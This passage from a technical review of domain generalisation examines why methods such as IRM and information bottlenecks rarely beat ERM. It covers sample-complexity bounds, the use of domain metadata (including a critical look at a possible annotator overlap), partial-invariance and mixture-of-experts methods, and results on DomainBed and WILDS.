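Accuracy on sketches fell from 82.6 to 44.1 per cent, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. Sketches lack the colour and texture of the other three styles, so a model that has kept only those cues has little information for classifying them. If the strong penalty had only made training harder, accuracy on photographs would probably have fallen too. The strongest setting in this test is IB-IRM's default, according to Vuong and colleagues.

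This result is consistent with Ahuja and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the invariant features stay within their training support. If texture counts as an invariant feature, sketches violate that assumption. But the theorem doesn't help much when some useful features may be missing at deployment.

### Which conditions must a good rule meet?

Vuong and colleagues use this trade-off to explain why so many methods fail to beat ERM. They look for a rule that is optimal in every domain, and assume that the invariant features determine the label probabilities and that the training domains cover all values of these features. A rule must then meet two necessary conditions:

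1. It is optimal in every training domain.
2. Its representation keeps all the information in the invariant features, though it may keep other information as well.

The first condition alone doesn't guarantee success, as the rule "grass means cow" illustrates. It does guarantee success when combined with any one of three others: the representation contains only invariant information, the training domains contain every combination of invariant and environmental features, or the rule stays optimal under every transformation that preserves the invariant features. Each family of methods tries to meet one of the conditions or relies on it.

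| Family | Condition it pursues or relies on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Representation alignment | Only invariant information | Different label frequencies force errors in the training domains |
| Invariant prediction | Every combination of features | Environmental features survive if there are too few domains |
| Data augmentation | All transformations that preserve the invariant features | An alteration that changes the correct label destroys invariant information |
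| Ensembles and weight averaging | All invariant information kept | The unreliable features may survive as well |

Nobody can verify the three further conditions from a few training domains, so in practice each method acts as a penalty that reduces the number of acceptable rules. The penalty helps if it removes bad rules and keeps good ones, but it can also remove good ones.

The first necessary condition leads to a simple proof that ERM and IRM tie when some rule is optimal in every training domain. Any rule that minimises the average risk must then also be optimal in each domain, since otherwise the first rule would have a lower average. Changing the last layer of such a rule cannot reduce its risk in any domain, so the rule satisfies IRM's constraint. ERM and IRM therefore have the same solutions, and any difference between their results must come from the optimisation or from limited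 data.

Domain generalisation methods can even do worse than ERM in this situation if their penalties keep training from reaching the optimal rule. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) proposes this as a general explanation for why they do worse. On most of the problems it considers, the specialised methods have a smaller gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance than ERM, but their out-of-distribution performance is still lower because their in-distribution performance falls by more than the gap narrows. The paper proposes applying a penalty only among rules that do not increase the training risk.

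That remedy makes sense when the invariant features are fully informative, but in the monitor example and Colored MNIST it would exclude the invariant rule, which gives up accuracy in training. Vuong and colleagues' first condition is therefore necessary for a rule that is optimal in every domain, but not for one that only limits error in the worst domain.

### Could any other method do better?

Although particular methods fail, a better one might exist. Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues compare ERM with the best possible algorithm in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022). They assume covariate shift and consider average performance over domains drawn at random from a population.

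With n domains and m examples from each, ERM's average error exceeds that of the best rule in its class by at most an amount proportional to

1/√(mn) + 1/√n,

for typical classes of models. The first term reflects the total number of examples, and the second the number of domains. With four hospitals and 10,000 patients from each, the first term is 0.005 and the second is 0.5. More patients from the same hospitals would barely change the sum, and halving the second term would take sixteen hospitals.

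No algorithm can improve on this rate for every problem of this type. The proof combines two extreme cases. If all domains are identical, the data amount to mn ordinary examples. If each domain contains a single patient repeated m times, the data amount to only n different examples. The usual limits on learning from a finite sample apply in both cases, and together they give a lower bound with the same two terms as the rate.

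The conclusion is similar if the domains are known to be alike. Suppose every example that can occur in one domain can occur in all of them, with probabilities that differ by at most a bounded factor. If ERM also achieves zero training error, the 1/√n term disappears, and enough data from one domain would do. The best possible algorithm again has the same rate as ERM.

These results concern the hardest problem of each type, so another method may do better on a particular problem. Two methods with the same rate can also differ by a constant factor. The theorem assumes covariate shift, so it doesn't apply to the cases that IRM was designed for. In Colored MNIST and the monitor example, the probability of the label given the whole input changes between domains.

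Beating ERM under covariate shift takes extra knowledge. Gouk and colleagues suggest choosing a class of models that already ignores a known source of variation, such as rotation, because this leaves less to learn from the data. They also recommend stronger regularisation than for ordinary prediction, since a complex model can overfit the training domains as well as the training examples. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* proves that no method that learns a representation without any knowledge of the target can outperform a constant representation on every possible target.

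### How many domains are enough?

Dwork and colleagues ask how many domains a learner needs to do reasonably well in almost every new domain, not just on average. They assume nothing about how domains resemble one another, except that some rule has fairly low error in all of them. Their answer depends on the *domain shattering dimension*, which measures how freely the available rules can combine low error in some domains with high error in others.

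The dimension d depends on an error threshold τ and a margin α, for example 30 per cent and 10 percentage points. A rule succeeds in a domain if its error there is below τ − α, here 20 per cent, and fails if its error is above τ. The rules *shatter* a set of domains if, for every subset, some rule succeeds in all the domains in the subset and fails in all the others in the set. Shattering a set of two hospitals takes four rules: one that succeeds in both, one that fails in both, one that succeeds in the first and fails in the second, and one that does the reverse. The dimension d is the size of the largest set that the rules shatter.

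After training on n randomly drawn domains, a learner that minimises the largest training-domain error will, with probability at least 1 − δ, exceed τ in at most a share

O((d·log² n + log(1/δ))/n)

of new domains. Here O hides a constant factor. A nearly matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better in general. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a dimension of 10 calls for about 100 domains if the rule may fail in 10 per cent of new ones, and about 1,000 if it may fail in 1 per cent.

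The dimension can be small even for complex models if the domains are alike, because a rule that succeeds in one domain then succeeds in the others. At worst, it is proportional to the VC dimension, a standard measure of a model class's flexibility, times log(1/α). Any class that is learnable from ordinary data is therefore also learnable across domains. But the VC dimension of a large neural network is so high that this bound gives no guarantee when there are only a handful of domains.

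ERM isn't always good enough when the goal is low error in the worst domain. Dwork and colleagues give an example with two rules. The first has a 30 per cent error in every domain. The second has no error in half the domains and a 50 per cent error in the rest. ERM tends to choose the second because its average error is 25 per cent, while minimising the largest error favours the first. With five training domains, minimising the largest error leads to the wrong choice only if all five come from the easy half, which happens about 3 per cent of the time. ERM's near-optimality in Gouk and colleagues' analysis therefore depends on the goal being low average error.

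Wang, Wu and Zhang prove a lower bound on how many training domains any algorithm needs for a small error, and attribute the weak results on DomainBed to having too few training domains. *Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization*, from 2026, finds that under some conditions ERM's error rate is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, even though ERM doesn't estimate how far the target is from the training domains. The paper offers this as an explanation of the DomainBed results.

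Limited computing power can also matter. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, also by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, considers new domains that are weighted combinations of the training domains. Interpolation uses only positive weights, as in GroupDRO's guarantee, while extrapolation also allows negative ones. The test domain of Colored MNIST is an extrapolation. Colour and label agree 80 per cent of the time in the first training domain and 90 per cent in the second, so weights of 8 and −7 give the test domain's 10 per cent agreement (8 × 80 − 7 × 90 = 10).

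The paper describes learning as a repeated game in which an adversary presents new domains. Extrapolation requires much more computation than interpolation but a similar amount of data. ERM, possibly with added noise, is optimal in the worst case for both tasks. Because the game is repeated, this optimality does not guarantee good accuracy the first time a relation reverses, which is when ERM fails on Colored MNIST.

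### The conditions side by side

| Condition | Method affected | Why ERM ties or wins |
|---|---|---|
| No more training domains than environmental features, in the linear model | IRM and several alternatives | **Tie possible.** A combination of environmental features looks stable in every training domain |
| A flexible model, and a new domain far from the training domains | IRMv1 | **Tie possible.** The model can look invariant in training and behave like ERM elsewhere |
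| A very reliable invariant feature, in the shape and colour example | IRMv1 with a strong penalty | **ERM can win on loss.** A rule that relies more on colour also has a zero penalty |
| Limited data and an exact constraint | IRM | **ERM can win.** Sampling error can leave only a constant rule |
| Some rule is optimal in every training domain | IRM | **Tie.** Both methods accept the same rules |
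| The new domain lacks features that the training domains share | Information bottleneck | **ERM can win.** The bottleneck may have discarded the features that remain |
| Covariate shift, with average error as the goal | Every general-purpose method | **Near tie in the worst case.** ERM already has the best possible rate |

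## What happens when the relation between inputs and labels changes?

In the monitor example, "predict X₁" was the safe rule because the monitor changed while the effect of exposure on severity stayed the same. If instead the monitor works as before but the effect of exposure changes, the relation that IRM relies on no longer holds in the new domain.

### Reversing the label's own mechanism

Let the deployment domain have σ² = 10 and

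- Y = −X₁ + U
- X₂ = Y + V

with the same noise terms as before. The rule "predict X₁" misses by Y − X₁ = −2X₁ + U, so its mean squared error is 4 × 10 + 10 = 50. The pooled rule predicts X₁/16 + 15X₂/16. Since X₂ = Y + V, it misses by

Y − X₁/16 − 15(Y + V)/16 = (Y − X₁ − 15V)/16 = (−2X₁ + U − 15V)/16,

which has a mean square of (40 + 10 + 225)/256 ≈ 1.07.

| Deployment domain (σ² = 10) | Pooled rule | "Predict X₁" | Always predict 0 |
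|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.92 | 10 | 20 |
| The monitor's mechanism reverses | 73.6 | 10 | 20 |
| The severity's mechanism reverses | 1.07 | 50 | 20 |
| Both reverse | 78.4 | 50 | 20 |

Which rule does better depends on which mechanism changes. The "invariant" rule does worse than ignoring the inputs when the effect of exposure changes, and the pooled rule does worse than ignoring them when the monitor changes. Changes milder than a full reversal have similar effects. If Y = kX₁ + U, the squared error of "predict X₁" rises by 10(k − 1)², and that of the pooled rule by only 1/256 as much. If exposure no longer has any effect (k = 0), for instance because everyone in the new population takes a drug that blocks it, the squared error is 20 for "predict X₁" and 0.96 for the pooled rule.

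The rankings of the other methods also change. A strong V-REx penalty selects the rule "predict the monitor reading", whose error is 81 if the monitor reverses but exactly 1 if only the severity's mechanism reverses. Matching features within each class also keeps the reading, and the distribution of X₂ given Y is unchanged in the third row.

Guarantees for causal features assume that the relation between those features and the label does not change. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) studies people who respond to a prediction rule by changing their own data, such as a driver who wants cheaper insurance. Adding safety features to a car lowers both the predicted and the true risk of a claim, while choosing another colour may lower only the predicted risk. A rule based on the label's direct causes is safe against the second kind of change, provided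 that nobody can alter how those causes produce the label. The paper also shows that a rule can safely include effects of the label if nobody can alter how those effects are produced, and that it then predicts at least as well as a rule based on the causes alone. Identifying these effects requires knowing which mechanisms can change.

Unlabelled data from the new domain would not settle the matter in the monitor example. Whether the monitor or the severity reverses, X₁ has variance 10, X₂ has variance 21 and their covariance is −10. All the variables are normal, so the two domains have exactly the same distribution of inputs. An analyst would notice that something had reversed, since the covariance in training is positive, but could not tell what. The best predictions in the two cases are

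- (X₁ − 10X₂)/11 if the monitor reverses
- (−X₁ + 10X₂)/11 if the severity reverses.

For any given patient, the answer in one domain is the negative of the answer in the other, so moving a prediction closer to one answer moves it away from the other. No rule can have an average error below 20 over the two domains, and always predicting 0 reaches this minimum.

### How much is information about the domain worth?

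If the right answer for the same input differs between domains, a model can be right in each domain only if it has information about which domain the input comes from. Zhu and colleagues analyse how much such information can help. They assume that each domain comes with *metadata* M, a partial description that is available in training and at deployment. When each domain is a person, M could be an annotator's age group or a sample of a product reviewer's other reviews. The original formulation of domain generalisation used a special case of M, the distribution of unlabelled inputs.

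*Domain-informed ERM* is ordinary ERM with the metadata as an extra input:

minimise over f: (1/N) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ ℓ(f(xᵢⱼ, mᵢ), yᵢⱼ).

Three error rates mark out what is possible, each belonging to the rule that picks the most probable label given what it knows:

- **No domain information:** R_pool = E[1 − max_k P(Y = k | X)]. Pooled ERM can't do better than this, and neither can any other method that predicts from the input alone.
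- **Partial information:** R_DI = E[1 − max_k P(Y = k | X, M)]. This is the limit for domain-informed ERM.
- **Full information:** R_full = E[1 − max_k P(Y = k | X, D)], where D is the domain itself.

More information can't raise the best achievable error, so R_pool ≥ R_DI ≥ R_full. Suppose younger and older annotators are equally common, and 90 per cent of the younger annotators and 20 per cent of the older ones call a sentence offensive. Without domain information, the best guess is "offensive", which 55 per cent of annotators choose, so the error is 45 per cent. A rule that uses the age group is wrong for 10 per cent of the younger annotators and 20 per cent of the older ones, or 15 per cent overall. If each annotator always gives the same answer, a rule that uses the annotator's identity makes no errors.

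Zhu and colleagues define a class of problems with posterior drift by two numbers. The margin γ is the smallest gap, over all inputs and metadata, between the probabilities of the most likely and the second most likely label. The disagreement ε is the probability that the best answer to an input changes when one redraws the metadata at random. For every problem in the class,

R_pool − R_DI ≥ γε/2.

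In the proof, using the metadata helps only where the best pooled rule and the best informed rule disagree. There, the informed rule picks the most likely label and the pooled rule picks at best the second most likely, so the pooled rule's probability of being correct is lower by at least γ. The gain in accuracy is therefore at least γ times the rate at which the two rules disagree.

For the second step, fix an input and let q be the probability that the informed rule gives the same answer as the pooled rule. Two independent draws of the metadata both lead to that answer with probability q², so they lead to different answers with probability at most 1 − q² = (1 + q)(1 − q) ≤ 2(1 − q). The probability that the informed rule disagrees with the pooled rule, 1 − q, is therefore at least half the probability that two draws lead to different answers. Averaging over inputs gives the lower bound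 ε/2.

For the offensive sentence, γ is 0.6, because the older annotators split 80 to 20, and ε is 0.5. The theorem guarantees a gain of 15 percentage points, and the actual gain is 30. The margin condition is demanding, because a near tie within one group of annotators on a single input brings γ and the guaranteed gain close to zero. A more general version of the theorem avoids this by averaging the margin over the cases where the two rules disagree.

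Domain-informed ERM still needs an invariance assumption, but a weaker one. Only the distribution of the label given the input and the metadata must stay the same in new domains. It also needs domain coverage, so in the monitor example, a note that a new hospital's patients take the blocking drug would help only if some training hospital also had such patients.

### When can domain information not help?

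In the opposite case, one rule picks the most probable label in every domain. Zhu and colleagues call this rule a *universal Bayes classifier*. If it exists, R_pool equals R_DI, so knowing the domain cannot lower the best achievable error. They argue that standard image benchmarks have such a classifier, since a dog is labelled a dog in both photographs and sketches, and that this is why ERM is hard to beat on them.

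The condition requires only that the most probable label stay the same across domains, so the probabilities may vary. Colored MNIST violates it because the best rule predicts one label from a given colour in the training domains and the other label in the test domain.

The condition also holds automatically if no input can occur in two domains, because a single function can then give each domain its own answers. It is therefore a weaker explanation of ERM's success than it may seem. Even if some function is right on both photographs and sketches, a model trained on photographs may not find it.

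Even when a universal Bayes classifier exists, metadata can help a model that is too simple to represent it. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one numerical input. In the first domain, the inputs lie between 0 and 2, and the label changes at 1. In the second, they lie between 4 and 6, and the label changes at 5. A rule with a single threshold can be right in only one domain, and is wrong for half the inputs in the other. Metadata let the rule use a different threshold in each domain, which removes all errors. A more flexible model can represent the universal classifier without metadata, so the benefit should shrink as models grow.

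They tested this prediction on PACS, using short descriptions such as "a pencil sketch" as the metadata. They trained a linear classifier on features from frozen pretrained image encoders, leaving out one style each time.

| PACS accuracy (%) | Small encoder, pooled | Small encoder, informed | Large encoder, pooled | Large encoder, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.0 | 95.4 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
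| DINOv2 | 87.6 | 89.0 | 96.1 | 96.3 |
| DINOv3 | 91.7 | 93.3 | 95.4 | 96.2 |

The gain is smaller with the large encoder in all three families, as the theory predicts. But with a medium-sized DINOv3 encoder the gain was 2.7 points, larger than with the small one. It came from a single style, photographs, where accuracy rose from 79.6 to 90.8 per cent. Accuracy on the other three styles barely changed.

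### Experiments with reviewers and annotators

Amazon reviews provide a test with real posterior drift, because two people can use the same words and give different star ratings. The training set contains 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the test set has reviews by 1,334 others. Zhu and colleagues gave the model the review to classify and 20 other reviews by the same person, without their star ratings. Average accuracy was 73.4 per cent, against 72.2 per cent for pooled ERM with the same language model. At the 10th percentile of reviewers, accuracy was 56.4 per cent, against 55.1 per cent for pooled ERM.

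A gain of about one point is hard to distinguish from chance in this experiment, since the reported uncertainty for pooled ERM's average is 1.1 points. Further runs with frozen text features also gave small gains in average accuracy, of 0.2 to 1.1 points. Either reviewers differ less than the theory's examples suggest, or a person's writing reveals little about how that person awards stars.

The annotator experiment gave a far larger effect. The task is to predict how positive a given annotator will judge a sentence to be, on a five-point scale. The metadata, which Zhu and colleagues added to the text as a prompt, are the annotator's answers to questions about age, race, region, income, education, politics and other characteristics.

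| Method | Uses metadata at test time | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | No | 48.1 |
| CORAL | No | 48.4 |
| GroupDRO | No | 49.1 |
| Pooled ERM | No | 49.1 |
| D3G | Yes | 54.2 |
| Domain-informed ERM | Yes | 90.5 |

The methods that ignore the annotator all score about the same, which fits the theory, since R_pool limits them all. The difference between the last two rows is harder to explain, because D3G, an earlier method, also uses annotator profiles. Zhu and colleagues point to D3G's design, which trains a separate output layer for each training domain and uses the metadata to weight the layers' predictions. With 1,481 annotators who supply about 40 labels each, each layer has very little training data.

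This may explain why D3G does badly, but not how domain-informed ERM can be right nine times out of ten on a task where people disagree so much. One likely reason is that the test annotators were also in the training set. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used the same sentiment data, with the same number of annotators and matching training and test sizes, and its training and test sets share annotators. Zhu and colleagues do not mention such an overlap, but the matching figures suggest that their split has it too. A profile with a dozen answers could identify many people almost uniquely, so a model could learn individual habits instead of how age or politics affects judgement.

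Even this does not explain the whole gap. Deng and colleagues gave each annotator a learned vector, so their model had the identity of whoever was judging each sentence. A profile can't contain more information about a person than the person's identity does, yet the team's best accuracy was 69.8 per cent. The BERT model that reached 90.5 per cent with profiles reached 64.6 per cent with these vectors. Deng and colleagues also trained for three passes through the data, while Zhu and colleagues trained for ten with a higher learning rate, which would make it easier to memorise individual annotators.

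How the model combines its inputs matters. When Zhu and colleagues froze the text features and trained a linear classifier on top, profiles added less than one point. Such a classifier can learn that some people are more positive in general, but not that they react differently to particular sentences. A small neural network in its place gained 23 to 30 points. Either an interaction between person and sentence or memorisation of individuals would produce this pattern.

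Deng and colleagues found that their annotator vectors did not help for annotators who were absent from training. Accuracy on the sentiment data was 43.9 per cent with text alone and between 37.0 and 40.8 per cent with the vectors. This result doesn't rule out a benefit from profiles, because a new person's profile might be informative, while a new person's vector is uninformative by construction. Until someone repeats the profile experiment with unseen annotators, the Amazon result is the better guide to how much domain information helps in a new domain.

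### Splitting the label's mechanism into a fixed and a varying part

Metadata are not always available. Several recent methods instead weaken the assumption of full invariance, allowing part of the relation between inputs and label to change.

Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, assume that the probability of each label has the form

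P(Y = y | X_S = x) = ρ_y(x, ψₑ(x)),

where X_S is a subset of the inputs. The function ρ_y is the same in every domain, while ψₑ may differ from one domain to the next but must be something one can estimate without labels.

They construct the two parts from a variable that the label affects through a stable mechanism. Suppose that, among patients with a given exposure, a monitor reading averages 10 for those who are ill and 2 for those who are healthy, and that these averages are the same at every hospital. If p is the share of these patients who are ill at the new hospital, their average reading there must be 10p + 2(1 − p). If that average is 4, then p = (4 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 25 per cent. The two averages by diagnosis come from the labelled training data, and the overall average comes from unlabelled patients at the new hospital. Repeating the calculation for each level of exposure gives the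 new relation between exposure and disease, even if it is the reverse of the old one.

The method needs unlabelled data from the target domain, so it belongs to domain adaptation in the terms used so far. It also has these requirements:

- With L possible labels, there must be L − 1 effects with stable mechanisms, and their averages must differ enough between labels for the equations to have a unique solution.
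- X_S must include any other causes of those effects, and must not include any effect of the label.

The calculation fails if the change is in the monitor. If the new hospital's monitor reads two units too high, an average of 4 means that none of these patients is ill, but the method still estimates that 25 per cent are. The earlier ambiguity therefore remains, and the method resolves it by assuming that the effect is stable.

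Goddard and Xiang tested their method on simulated data with two labels, where the coefficients linking the causes to the label were between 1 and 2 in training and between −4 and 0 in the test domain. Their method was right about 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 45 per cent for an ordinary neural network and about 50 per cent for a method that looks for invariant sets of inputs. They designed the simulation to satisfy the method's assumptions, but the algorithm still had to find the stable effect by checking which relations held across the training domains.

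They also used measurements from a *light tunnel*, a tabletop device with sensors that record light from an adjustable lamp. The task was to infer which of three brightness levels the green light was set to, and the domains differed in their range of brightness. The neural network version of their method was the most accurate whichever domain they held out. The experiment changes how often each label occurs but not the label's effects, so it resembles label shift more than a reversed mechanism.

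### Hidden causes that vary between domains

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim divide the relation differently, and need no data from the target. They assume that an unobserved variable U influences both the input and the label, and write

P(y | x) = Σ_u P(u | x) · P(y | x, u).

In their example, x is a moral question, y is a person's answer, and u describes the values of the person who chose to respond. The first factor, which they call *abduction*, infers who probably answered. The second, *deduction*, predicts what such a person would say. Only deduction has to be the same in every domain.

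Suppose 80 per cent of people who judge actions by their outcomes would approve of a risky drug trial, and 20 per cent of people who judge by rules would. If nine in ten members of a panel judge by outcomes, 74 per cent of the panel would approve. If nine in ten judge by rules, 26 per cent would. The best prediction for the same question reverses, even though the approval rate within each group stays the same.

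The training data show only the sum. Approval of 74 per cent could also come from an even mixture of two groups with approval rates of 100 and 48 per cent. The method therefore generates plausible target domains from the many ways of splitting the learned prediction into the two factors, and trains for the worst of these domains. To make this manageable, it assumes that both factors are simple functions of features from a pretrained model.

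Jalaldoust and Bareinboim report that their method reaches 76 per cent accuracy on Colored MNIST with the reversed colours as the test domain, which is about the best any rule that ignores colour can do. ERM, IRM, GroupDRO, V-REx and CORAL all fell to around 10 per cent. On PACS and OfficeHome, where Jalaldoust and Bareinboim describe the assumption as only approximately true, their method is competitive with existing ones.

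### Invariances that only some domains share

A relation can also be stable in some domains and absent from others. Fur texture may help to identify a dog in photographs and paintings but not in line drawings. Matching features across all three styles would discard texture, although it remains useful for two of them. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) proves that under exact class-conditional matching, each additional domain can reduce but never increase the information the best features retain about the label.

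They measured this effect on rotated and coloured digits by adding training domains while keeping the total amount of training fixed. With a weak CORAL penalty, accuracy peaked at 72.0 per cent, then fell by 2.6 points as they added more domains. With a penalty 500 times as strong, accuracy peaked at 67.7 per cent, then fell by 7.9 points.

Their own method, MESSI, contains six small networks, or *experts*, and a router that weights the experts according to the input. Within each class, it matches features only between domains that use the same expert. Extra terms in the objective favour clear routing choices, use of all the experts, and differences between them.

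MESSI averaged 66.2 per cent on four DomainBed collections, compared with 61.9 for ERM using the same pretrained network. Much of this gain may come from the experts, because GMoE, an earlier mixture of experts, reached 64.2. A version of MESSI that needs less computation, and measures the mismatch with MMD, scored 64.3. The full version takes about twelve times as long to train as ERM on a standard network.

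A comparison on PACS helps to isolate the role of matching, since all the variants have the same architecture.

| Where the method matches features | PACS accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 89.1 |
| Across all domains | 87.1 |
| Across randomly chosen pairs of domains | 87.0 |
| Where the router selects, without the terms for clear and balanced routing | 89.0 |
| Where the router selects, with those terms | 90.9 |

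Global matching lowers accuracy by two points, and matching random pairs does no better. Matching only the pairs that the router selects avoids this drop, but the routing terms are also needed for accuracy to exceed that of the model without matching. The evidence that global matching hurts accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that selective matching improves it.

MESSI assumes that one can tell from an input which group of domains it resembles, and that a new domain resembles at least one group. Its final prediction is still a single function of the input, so R_pool limits it as it does any other method that predicts this way.

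*Beyond Invariance* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to individual features in models that judge sentiment from several kinds of input, such as speech and video. The method replaces one feature at a time with its value from a similar example in another domain, and measures how much the prediction changes. It removes features with little effect, keeps those whose effect is stable across domains, and weakens the rest. Its accuracy on shifted data was 1.5 and 1.7 points higher than the best competing results on two standard datasets.

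This test checks whether the model's use of a feature is stable across domains, not whether the feature's relation to the true label is stable. In the monitor example, raising the reading by one unit raises the pooled rule's prediction by 15/16 in every domain, including one where the monitor has reversed.

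## Do domain generalisation methods beat ERM on benchmarks?

On the standard image benchmarks, most specialised methods score about the same as ERM when all use the same network and the same amount of tuning. They beat ERM most clearly on datasets designed so that a correlation changes between training and test, but even there researchers often needed labelled test data to find settings that worked. Recent results on video, sound and machine vibration are more favourable to the specialised methods.

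### How DomainBed compares algorithms

Before 2020, researchers tested their algorithms with different networks, data splits and amounts of tuning, so nobody could tell which differences in results came from the algorithms. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz reran the algorithms under one set of rules. Their software, DomainBed, includes seven image datasets: Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST, PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet. The domains differ in the angle of the digits in Rotated MNIST, and in the style of the pictures in PACS and OfficeHome.

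For each algorithm and each test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, then repeated the whole study twice. All algorithms started from the same pretrained network, a ResNet-50, except on the digit datasets. The first version of the study compared nine algorithms. The figures below come from the 2021 version, which compared fourteen and for which they trained 58,000 models.

ERM was stronger than the earlier literature suggested. It scored 77.5 per cent on VLCS, where the best published result was 75.9, and 66.5 on OfficeHome, where the best was 65.5. On PACS, three published methods still beat it, the best scoring 87.8 per cent against ERM's 85.5. Much of ERM's strength came from the larger network. With a ResNet-18, which many earlier papers used, ERM scored only 79.1 per cent on PACS, so changing the network can affect accuracy more than changing the algorithm.

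### Why choosing the final model requires an assumption

Different settings, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty, produce different models, and someone has to choose one. In ordinary machine learning, held-out data from the same source guide the choice. In domain generalisation the target supplies no data, so any choice rests on a belief about how the target relates to the training domains. DomainBed includes three selection rules:

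- **Training-domain validation** sets aside 20 per cent of each training domain and picks the model with the highest accuracy on those data. It assumes that the target resembles the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains with each combination of settings several times, omitting a different training domain each time, and picks the settings with the highest average accuracy on the omitted domains. It assumes that the training domains and the target are draws from one population of domains.
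- **Test-domain validation** picks the model with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this the *oracle* and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark.

When the target is the Colored MNIST domain with reversed colours, both training-domain and leave-one-domain-out validation favour models that rely on colour, because colour usually agrees with the label in both training domains. Detecting this mistake requires labels from the target domain.

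DomainBed's results for this target follow the same pattern.

| Accuracy on the reversed domain (%) | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0 | 10.0 | 28.7 |
| GroupDRO | 10.0 | 10.2 | 36.8 |
| MMD | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50.6 |
| V-REx | 10.2 | 10.1 | 55.2 |
| IRM | 10.2 | 23.1 | 58.5 |

IRM leads ERM by 30 points when test labels are used to select models, but the lead disappears with training-domain validation. The 23.1 in the middle column is an average over three repetitions with a standard error of 10.7, so it probably reflects a lucky model choice in one repetition. Even 58.5 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

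Leave-one-domain-out validation can also fail in the opposite direction. When the target is the domain with 90 per cent agreement, the relation between colour and label in one training domain is the reverse of that in the other. A model that uses colour therefore does worse than chance when trained on one and tested on the other, so this validation method tends to favour settings under which the model learns almost nothing. This probably explains why ERM scored 50.0 per cent on that target, compared with 71.7 per cent under training-domain validation.

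Choosing settings by test accuracy also favours methods whose results vary a lot between settings. If the test accuracies of 20 settings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best will on average be 1.9 points above the mean. With a standard deviation of 3 points, it will be 5.6 points above. A method with an extra penalty to tune often varies more than ERM, so it can gain more from this rule even if its typical accuracy is no higher. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm without its own rule for choosing settings is incomplete.

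### What DomainBed found

The table gives average accuracy over all seven datasets for ERM and ten of the other algorithms. SagNet randomises the style of an image while keeping its content.

| Average accuracy (%) | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| SagNet | 67.2 | 63.6 | 68.7 |
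| Mixup | 66.7 | 63.8 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | 66.7 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| DANN | 66.1 | 63.4 | 67.7 |
| CDANN | 65.6 | 62.2 | 68.2 |
| V-REx | 65.6 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| GroupDRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| MMD | 63.3 | 60.7 | 66.9 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under any selection rule. That is true in the first and last columns, but CORAL leads by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation. None of the improvements over ERM was statistically significant. Access to test labels raised ERM's average by 2.1 points, more than any algorithm gained over ERM.

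Many methods score close to ERM partly because they contain it as a special case. IRM and CORAL, for example, are almost the same as ERM when the penalty strength is near zero, and the hyperparameter search can select such settings. We therefore can't conclude from a tie that a method's penalty was harmless, since the selected model may have been trained with very little of it.

The lower averages of IRM and V-REx come mostly from one dataset. Vuong and colleagues list the following results for the five image collections. They give 73.5 for ERM on VLCS, but their average implies 77.5, which is also DomainBed's figure.

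| Accuracy (%) | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average of five | Average without DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 78.5 | 83.5 | 64.3 | 47.6 | 33.9 | 61.6 | 68.5 |
| V-REx | 78.3 | 84.9 | 66.4 | 46.4 | 33.6 | 61.9 | 69.0 |

Apart from that one entry, the individual accuracies are identical to DomainBed's, so they were probably reprinted from it and don't independently confirm its results. Without DomainNet, the three methods are within half a point of one another.

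DomainNet is by far the largest of the collections, with 586,575 images in 345 classes. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note that DomainBed's usual 5,000 training steps are too few for the training loss to converge on DomainNet. When they used 15,000 steps and a differently pretrained network, IRM scored 39.1 per cent and ERM 39.3 per cent. IRM's large deficit may therefore have come from incomplete training, although the change in pretraining could also have narrowed the gap.

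### Do the methods help with shifts that occur in practice?

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications. The domains include 323 camera traps, 5 hospitals, 2,586 product reviewers and 8,421 code repositories. Five datasets test domain generalisation, where all the test domains are new. One tests *subpopulation shift*, where the test domains also appear in training but in different proportions. The usual aim there is high accuracy on the domain where the model does worst. The other four datasets combine both kinds of shift.

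On every dataset, ERM did substantially worse out of distribution than in distribution, and existing methods for handling such shifts did not remove the gap. Accuracy can also differ greatly between domains. One model that classified land use from satellite images was right for 55.3 per cent of test images from the Americas but only 32.8 per cent of those from Africa, although it had trained on images from both.

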